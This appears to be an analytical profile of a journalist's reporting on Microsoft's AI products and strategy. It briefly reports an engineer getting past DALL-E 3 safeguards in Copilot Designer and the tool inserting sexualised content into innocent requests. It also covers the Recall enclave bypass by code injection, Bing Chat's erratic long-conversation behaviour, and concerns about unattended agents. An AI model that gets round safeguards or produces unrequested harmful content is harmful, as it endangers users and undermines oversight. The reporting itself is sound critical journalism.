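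Warren reported in *Microsoft launches Recall and AI-powered Windows search for Copilot Plus PCs* that Microsoft released Recall to all Copilot Plus PCs on 25 April 2025. Axios' *Microsoft makes delayed AI Recall feature available* (2025) confirms the date and calls the security changes significant. Microsoft's post, *Copilot+ PCs are the most performant Windows PCs ever built* (2025), announced Recall's "general availability" but still labelled it a preview.

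### The released version

The redesign did not satisfy everyone. Signal now blocks Windows from taking screenshots of chats in its messaging app by default, and says Recall is the reason. Someone who sends a disappearing message cannot control whether the recipient's PC records it, and Microsoft's encryption does not change that. Shortly before the general release, the University of Pennsylvania's security office urged its administrators to disable Recall on security, legal and privacy grounds (GeekWire, 2026).

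In 2026 Alexander Hagenah, who created TotalRecall, wrote a new version of the tool that bypassed the enclave. It inserts its own code into a Windows program that Recall uses, then collects the decrypted snapshots that the enclave releases when the user signs in to Recall, without breaking the encryption. According to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*, this requires no administrator rights. Hagenah compared the result to a titanium vault door in a drywall wall. He sent Microsoft the details on 6 March, and the company replied that the method stayed within Recall's documented design because it works only for someone already running code as the logged-in user.

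Microsoft is right that the enclave has to release data when the user asks for it. But Beaumont had described the threat of malware running as the logged-in user in 2024, and Microsoft had said its time limits would restrict malware that tried to "ride along" with a user's sign-in. Weston had also told The Verge that reaching the app outside the enclave would basically take a malicious kernel driver, meaning code in the deepest layer of Windows. Hagenah did it without one, so Weston's description was too generous. The released version is still much safer than the first, because a thief can no longer just copy a file.

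GeekWire dates the first TotalRecall to April 2025, but Warren had described the tool in June 2024. This error makes some criticism of the abandoned version of Recall look like criticism of the released one. GeekWire also reports that fewer than 10 percent of Windows 11 PCs can run Recall, which limits the harm for now.

### Copilot Designer

Warren played little part in the coverage of Copilot Designer, a Microsoft tool that uses OpenAI's DALL-E 3 to make images from written descriptions. Emma Roth wrote The Verge's story of 6 March 2024, *Microsoft AI engineer warns FTC about Copilot Designer safety concerns*, which relies on CNBC's report.

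The engineer was Shane Jones, who had worked at Microsoft for six years. He warned the company in December 2023 and posted his concerns on LinkedIn in January, but took the post down when Microsoft's lawyers asked him to, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft Engineer Says Copilot Needs Better Safeguards Against Violent Content*. He wrote to US senators that month. In March he wrote to Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency.

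Jones described two faults. A weakness in DALL-E 3 let him get past its safeguards, which matters mainly when a user is trying to misuse the tool. The tool also added harmful content to pictures when the user had asked for something innocent. He said it produced sexualised images of women this way, and Quartz reported that he had also obtained pictures of teenagers with assault rifles. This second fault is worse for ordinary users, who would have no reason to expect such pictures. CNN reported his complaint that Microsoft was marketing the tool as safe for children despite known risks. Jones called the problems systemic, but his examples cannot show how often they occurred.

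He wanted Microsoft to withdraw the tool until it had better safeguards, and the company refused. Fortune (2024) quoted Microsoft's reply to the letters, in which the company said it had recommended that he use its "robust internal reporting channels". By then he had spent three months trying to get the company to act.

Users exposed Bing Chat's behaviour, Beaumont, an outside researcher, exposed Recall's, and Jones, a Microsoft employee, exposed Copilot Designer's. As an employee, Jones was the least free to speak, while Beaumont, who had left Microsoft years before, could publish what he liked. Publicity brought quick changes to the first two products. Microsoft limited the length of Bing Chat's conversations three days after Roose's conversation with it, and made Recall opt-in four days after Warren's story about Beaumont. It is less clear how far publicity changed Copilot Designer. Recall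 was easier to fix because Microsoft could switch it off by default, encrypt its database and postpone its launch. Copilot Designer was already in use, and no single setting could stop it from sometimes adding sexual content to harmless requests. Unless it withdrew the product, Microsoft could only filter requests and pictures and accept that some would get through.

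## What did he report about Copilot and Microsoft's AI strategy?

On 15 November 2023, a few months before Shane Jones wrote to its board, Microsoft dropped the name Bing Chat and made Copilot the main name for its chatbot. Copilot Designer took its name from the same brand. Warren went on to cover how Microsoft used the brand, how much the company depended on OpenAI, and how it tried to reduce that dependence.

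### From Google to ChatGPT

In February 2023 Microsoft presented its chatbot as a way to win searches from Google. In *Microsoft rebrands Bing Chat to Copilot, to better compete with ChatGPT* (November 2023), Warren argued that the company was now targeting ChatGPT, OpenAI's own chatbot. He based this mostly on changes to the product. Copilot got its own web address, as ChatGPT had, so people no longer needed to go through Bing. Microsoft offered a free version to everyone and a paid one to businesses that used Microsoft 365, its office software. Days earlier, OpenAI had announced that 100 million people were using ChatGPT every week. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and was now competing with it for the same customers.

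Microsoft didn't describe the change that way, and Caitlin Roulston told Warren that Bing remained "a prominent brand". But a year later Yusuf Mehdi, the company's consumer marketing chief, largely supported Warren's account, telling him that Microsoft had started out "trying to revolutionize search" and had then moved to Copilot as a companion for everything.

Mehdi had once defended the Bing name. According to Warren's sources, he told employees at an internal meeting in February 2023 that company research had found people were "basically neutral on Bing", which made it a "neutral vessel" for the new chatbot. He valued awareness of the name at around $200 million and liked that it had only one syllable. Microsoft had therefore considered renaming the product and decided against it, then renamed it nine months later.

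Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had said he wanted to make Google dance. Nearly ten months after the launch, Google still had more than 91 percent of the search market, according to StatCounter figures that Warren cited. That share is good evidence that Bing had taken few searches from Google, though it doesn't show how many people used the chatbot. Warren wrote only that it was unclear whether the push into AI search had ever worked.

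### The hiring of Sam Altman

Two days after the renaming, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, but its executives found out only 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did, GeekWire reported in January 2026.

In the early hours of Monday 20 November, Warren reported in *Microsoft hires former OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* that Altman and OpenAI's former president, Greg Brockman, would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft. Nadella (2023) had announced the news himself in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*. Warren also noted that Altman would have the title of CEO, which Microsoft normally gives to the heads of large divisions or of companies it has bought, such as LinkedIn. He took this as a sign that Microsoft was treating the hire as a big acquisition.

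Later that day, Warren's own reporting cast doubt on the headline. Several sources told him that Altman was missing from Microsoft's staff directory and still had the status of an OpenAI guest. He posted this in *Turmoil at OpenAI*, a running feed he wrote with Jon Porter, Alex Heath, Nilay Patel and other colleagues. In The Verge's *Sam Altman is still trying to return as OpenAI CEO* (2023), Heath and Patel cited sources who called the hiring announcement a "holding pattern". By that evening, Nadella had said on television that he was "open to both options". On Tuesday, Warren reported that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, had offered to match the pay of OpenAI employees who wanted to follow Altman. OpenAI announced Altman's return that night.

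These reports can be checked against internal messages that became public in 2026 through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. By the Saturday evening, according to GeekWire, Microsoft had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary to support Altman, Microsoft RAI Inc. (short for "responsible artificial intelligence"). The company estimated that absorbing OpenAI's team would cost roughly $25 billion. Warren was therefore right about the scale of the plan but too quick to treat it as settled. Nadella testified that hiring Altman "was definitely not my preferred thing" and that the worst outcome would have been for OpenAI's people to join a competitor.

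The messages also show that Altman, while negotiating his return, asked Microsoft's executives about possible members of a new OpenAI board. Warren's posts did not report this. Scott replied "Strong strong no" to one name, which GeekWire identified in May 2026 as Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business. Nadella acknowledged in court that he had objected to her and another candidate because of their ties to competitors. He also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who later joined the board. In his public statement at the time, Nadella welcomed the new board as a step towards better governance but did not mention Microsoft's part in choosing it.

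Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the people he suggested had a background in safety. Nadella replied that he didn't think safety was the problem, and that OpenAI needed a board mature enough to make sure it "doesn't blow up". He also said that Altman had started the discussion and that OpenAI's board could have ignored his advice. Musk's side selected the documents to support its case, so they give a partial picture, but Nadella did not dispute his commercial reason for the objections.

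Microsoft later took an observer's seat on OpenAI's board and gave it up in July 2024. In a letter quoted in ABC News' *Microsoft quits OpenAI board seat*, Microsoft gave the new board's progress as its reason. A competition lawyer told the outlet that regulators' growing interest in such partnerships was probably a major factor. The seat mattered less because a 2019 agreement already prevented OpenAI from changing its corporate structure without Microsoft's approval. When OpenAI wanted to restructure in 2025, Microsoft used that approval right and received a 27 percent stake.

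Warren's *Court documents reveal Microsoft's early fears that OpenAI would partner with Amazon* (2026) focused on the early years of the partnership, when Microsoft executives were reluctant to pay for OpenAI's computing but worried that OpenAI would leave for Amazon and criticize Microsoft's cloud service. By 2023, OpenAI had become too important for Microsoft to lose.

### A companion with some of Sydney's personality

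In March 2024 Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman, co-founder of the AI company Inflection, to run a new division called Microsoft AI. Its first big product was a redesigned Copilot, released in October, which Warren thought looked a lot like Inflection's chatbot, Pi. In *Read Microsoft’s optimistic memo about the future of AI companions* (October 2024), he published the full memo in which Suleyman explained the project. Suleyman promised "an AI companion for everyone" that would be "always strongly aligned with your interests", adapt to its user's mannerisms and eventually act on the user's behalf, with permission. He also promised "patience and care" in releasing it. Warren called the memo optimistic and offered little commentary beyond a reminder that Suleyman had recently caused controversy by claiming that AI companies were free to copy anything on the open web.

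He was more critical in that week's newsletter, *How Microsoft is thinking about the future of Copilot and AI hardware*. Suleyman had shown reporters a voice feature that could recall earlier conversations. Warren used it for a few days and was surprised at how well it talked, but could not get it to remember anything from earlier conversations. He found that Copilot still gave wrong answers and got confused by basic questions, and he called it "still a solution looking for a problem". When he tried the WhatsApp version, it replied in Dutch to a simple question.

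In the same issue, Mehdi told Warren that Bing Chat's personality had "struck a chord with people but wasn't quite in the zone", and that Microsoft had now tuned it so that it worked. Microsoft was, in effect, deliberately bringing back some of Sydney's personality. Warren reported that the voice feature matched the user's mood, sounding flat with a sad user and lively with an excited one, and that it encouraged people to keep talking. Suleyman said that emotional interaction would be an important part of Copilot's next phase.

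A companion that copies its user's mood could have a milder form of Bing Chat's trouble in long conversations, especially with a distressed user. Microsoft may well have dealt with this, but Mehdi said the personality had been tuned and didn't explain how that addressed the problem. Warren moved on to the new features in Windows.

Warren thought AI was most useful inside the apps people already had. He expected Copilot Vision, which lets the chatbot see a web page, to cause less of a backlash than Recall had, because users had to switch Vision on. But he warned that Microsoft still had to convince Windows users that AI was not "a security or privacy nightmare". The company seems to have had trouble doing so. Wright (2026), in *Microsoft Thinks It’s Finally Figured Out Copilot This Time*, relayed a report that Microsoft was dropping the Copilot Plus PC name after the security concerns damaged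 its reputation.

### Microsoft's own models

For Suleyman's first year and a half at Microsoft, the company's deal with OpenAI barred it from pursuing artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match a person at most mental tasks, on its own. The deal also capped the computing power Microsoft could use to train a model, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*.

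Warren reported an early sign of change in September 2025. In *Microsoft favors Anthropic over OpenAI for Visual Studio Code*, he quoted Suleyman telling a staff meeting that Microsoft had trained its in-house model MAI-1-preview on only 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips, "a tiny cluster in the grand scheme of things", and would invest much more. Microsoft and OpenAI announced a preliminary new deal the week of the meeting and completed it in October. In November, Suleyman announced a team to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

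Suleyman called his goal "humanist superintelligence", a system that would always serve people, and said he rejected the idea of a race to artificial general intelligence. But he also told Goldman and Kahn that David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI adviser, was "totally right" that America should accelerate. To reconcile the two, he proposed going "as fast as possible within the constraints of making sure it doesn't harm ...". Most of the difficulty is deciding what those constraints are and who has the authority to enforce them.

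In March 2026 Nadella moved Suleyman off Copilot so that he could concentrate on models. Microsoft published the two men's messages to staff as *Announcing Copilot leadership update*. In his message, Nadella said he wanted models that would do well in evaluations, meet the needs of business customers and reduce the cost of running Microsoft's services. He also credited Suleyman with keeping human control at the centre of the work. Suleyman's message covered the business customers and the savings but did not mention safety or human control.

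The memo dealt with reporting lines, and Suleyman had set out his safety aims elsewhere. But while Microsoft can measure whether its models become cheaper and score better, neither man named a test that a model would have to pass before release, or a result that would lead Microsoft to hold one back. If the commercial and safety aims conflict, the commercial ones will be much easier to defend within the company.

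### Claude inside Microsoft

Warren has reported on the AI tools that Microsoft's own engineers use. Microsoft's coding assistant, GitHub Copilot, can run on models from several companies. In June 2025 Julia Liuson, the head of Microsoft's developer division, told staff in an email that Claude Sonnet 4, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, was the recommended choice, "based on internal benchmarks". Warren quoted the email that September, when Microsoft introduced a feature that picked a model automatically and relied mainly on Claude for paying users. He called this "a tacit admission" that Microsoft preferred Claude to OpenAI's GPT-5 for programming.

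The email is strong evidence of what Microsoft thought in June because the person in charge sent it. But it does not compare Claude with GPT-5, which OpenAI had not yet released. Warren acknowledged this gap and wrote that, as he understood it, the guidance had not changed, and the new feature supports his account.

*Claude Code is suddenly everywhere inside Microsoft*, a January 2026 issue of his newsletter, reported that Microsoft was encouraging thousands of employees to use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool and a direct competitor to GitHub Copilot. The division responsible for Windows, Office and Bing had been asking its staff to install Claude Code the week before. Software engineers were to use both tools and compare them, and designers and project managers with no coding experience were to try building prototypes.

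Frank Shaw, Microsoft's communications chief, replied that companies "regularly test and trial competing products" and that OpenAI remained its main partner for the most advanced models. An unnamed spokesperson gave LeadDev, a site for software engineering managers, the first of those statements word for word. Microsoft did not deny the report in either reply. Its explanation is reasonable but seems incomplete. Warren himself expected Microsoft's developers to keep using a mix of tools, but a trial involving thousands of people, some of whom had never written code, suggests that Microsoft saw something in Claude Code that its own product lacked.

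Warren also asked what this would mean for Microsoft's more than 100,000 code repositories. If people who cannot program start adding AI-written code to them, someone else has to catch the mistakes. He did not answer the question, and went on to discuss the likely effect on junior programming jobs.

### One Copilot

Warren complained in October 2024 that nobody at Microsoft was in charge of all of Copilot. One team built the consumer version and another built the work version. Mehdi defended the arrangement as "a really nice sweet spot" that let the consumer app move quickly.

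Microsoft gave up the split seventeen months later, when the March 2026 reorganisation put both versions of Copilot under Jacob Andreou, a former Snap executive. Suleyman told staff, "We all know this makes sense." By then, only about 20 million of Microsoft 365's 450 million customers, or about 4.5 percent, were paying for Copilot, and the free version was far behind ChatGPT, according to Herrera (2026), in *The 33-year-old executive Satya Nadella is trusting to save Microsoft’s AI strategy*. Warren had identified the split as a problem while Microsoft was still describing it as an advantage, although it was probably only one reason for Copilot's weak sales.

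The result was a single app, which Microsoft announced on 25 September 2026. It has a Home screen for chat and everyday work, a Code section that builds small programs from a description, and Autopilot, an agent that carries out long tasks by itself. Bishop (2026) reported in *Microsoft unveils all-in-one Copilot app, taking on Anthropic and OpenAI* that the app also includes full versions of Word, Excel and PowerPoint, and that Microsoft is charging for more of its AI by usage. On 4 December the coding tool reached the Windows app as a preview for testers in the US and Canada, according to Giret (2026) in *Copilot Code in Windows Copilot App is Now Available in Preview*.

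Autopilot runs in Microsoft's cloud, and the company advertises that it keeps working while its user sleeps, with "no constant monitoring required". In March Nadella had described AI carrying out multi-step tasks "with clear user control points". An agent can work unattended and still leave the user in control if it stops to ask before doing anything important. But an agent with access to someone's work can make a mistake that nobody sees until the morning, whereas Bing Chat could only upset or mislead the person reading its replies.

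### How good were his forecasts?

Warren's predictions about release dates have a decent record. A headline on his *Notepad* page said OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5 in August, and the model came out in August 2025. An earlier headline called OpenAI's open language model "imminent". OpenAI also released open models that August, but "imminent" is too vague to be much of a forecast.

Warren is less reliable on what companies will do when they have not yet decided. His clearest miss was the Altman story, where he took a chief executive's announcement at face value during a negotiation. In January 2026 he suggested, more cautiously, that Microsoft might eventually sell Claude Code to its cloud customers. The coding tool that Microsoft added to Copilot that September used GitHub Copilot's technology instead, although customers could choose Anthropic's Fable model to run it. Warren was right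 that Microsoft wanted Anthropic's models. But Microsoft may not have decided by January whether to sell a rival's product in place of its own, in which case no source inside the company could have told him.
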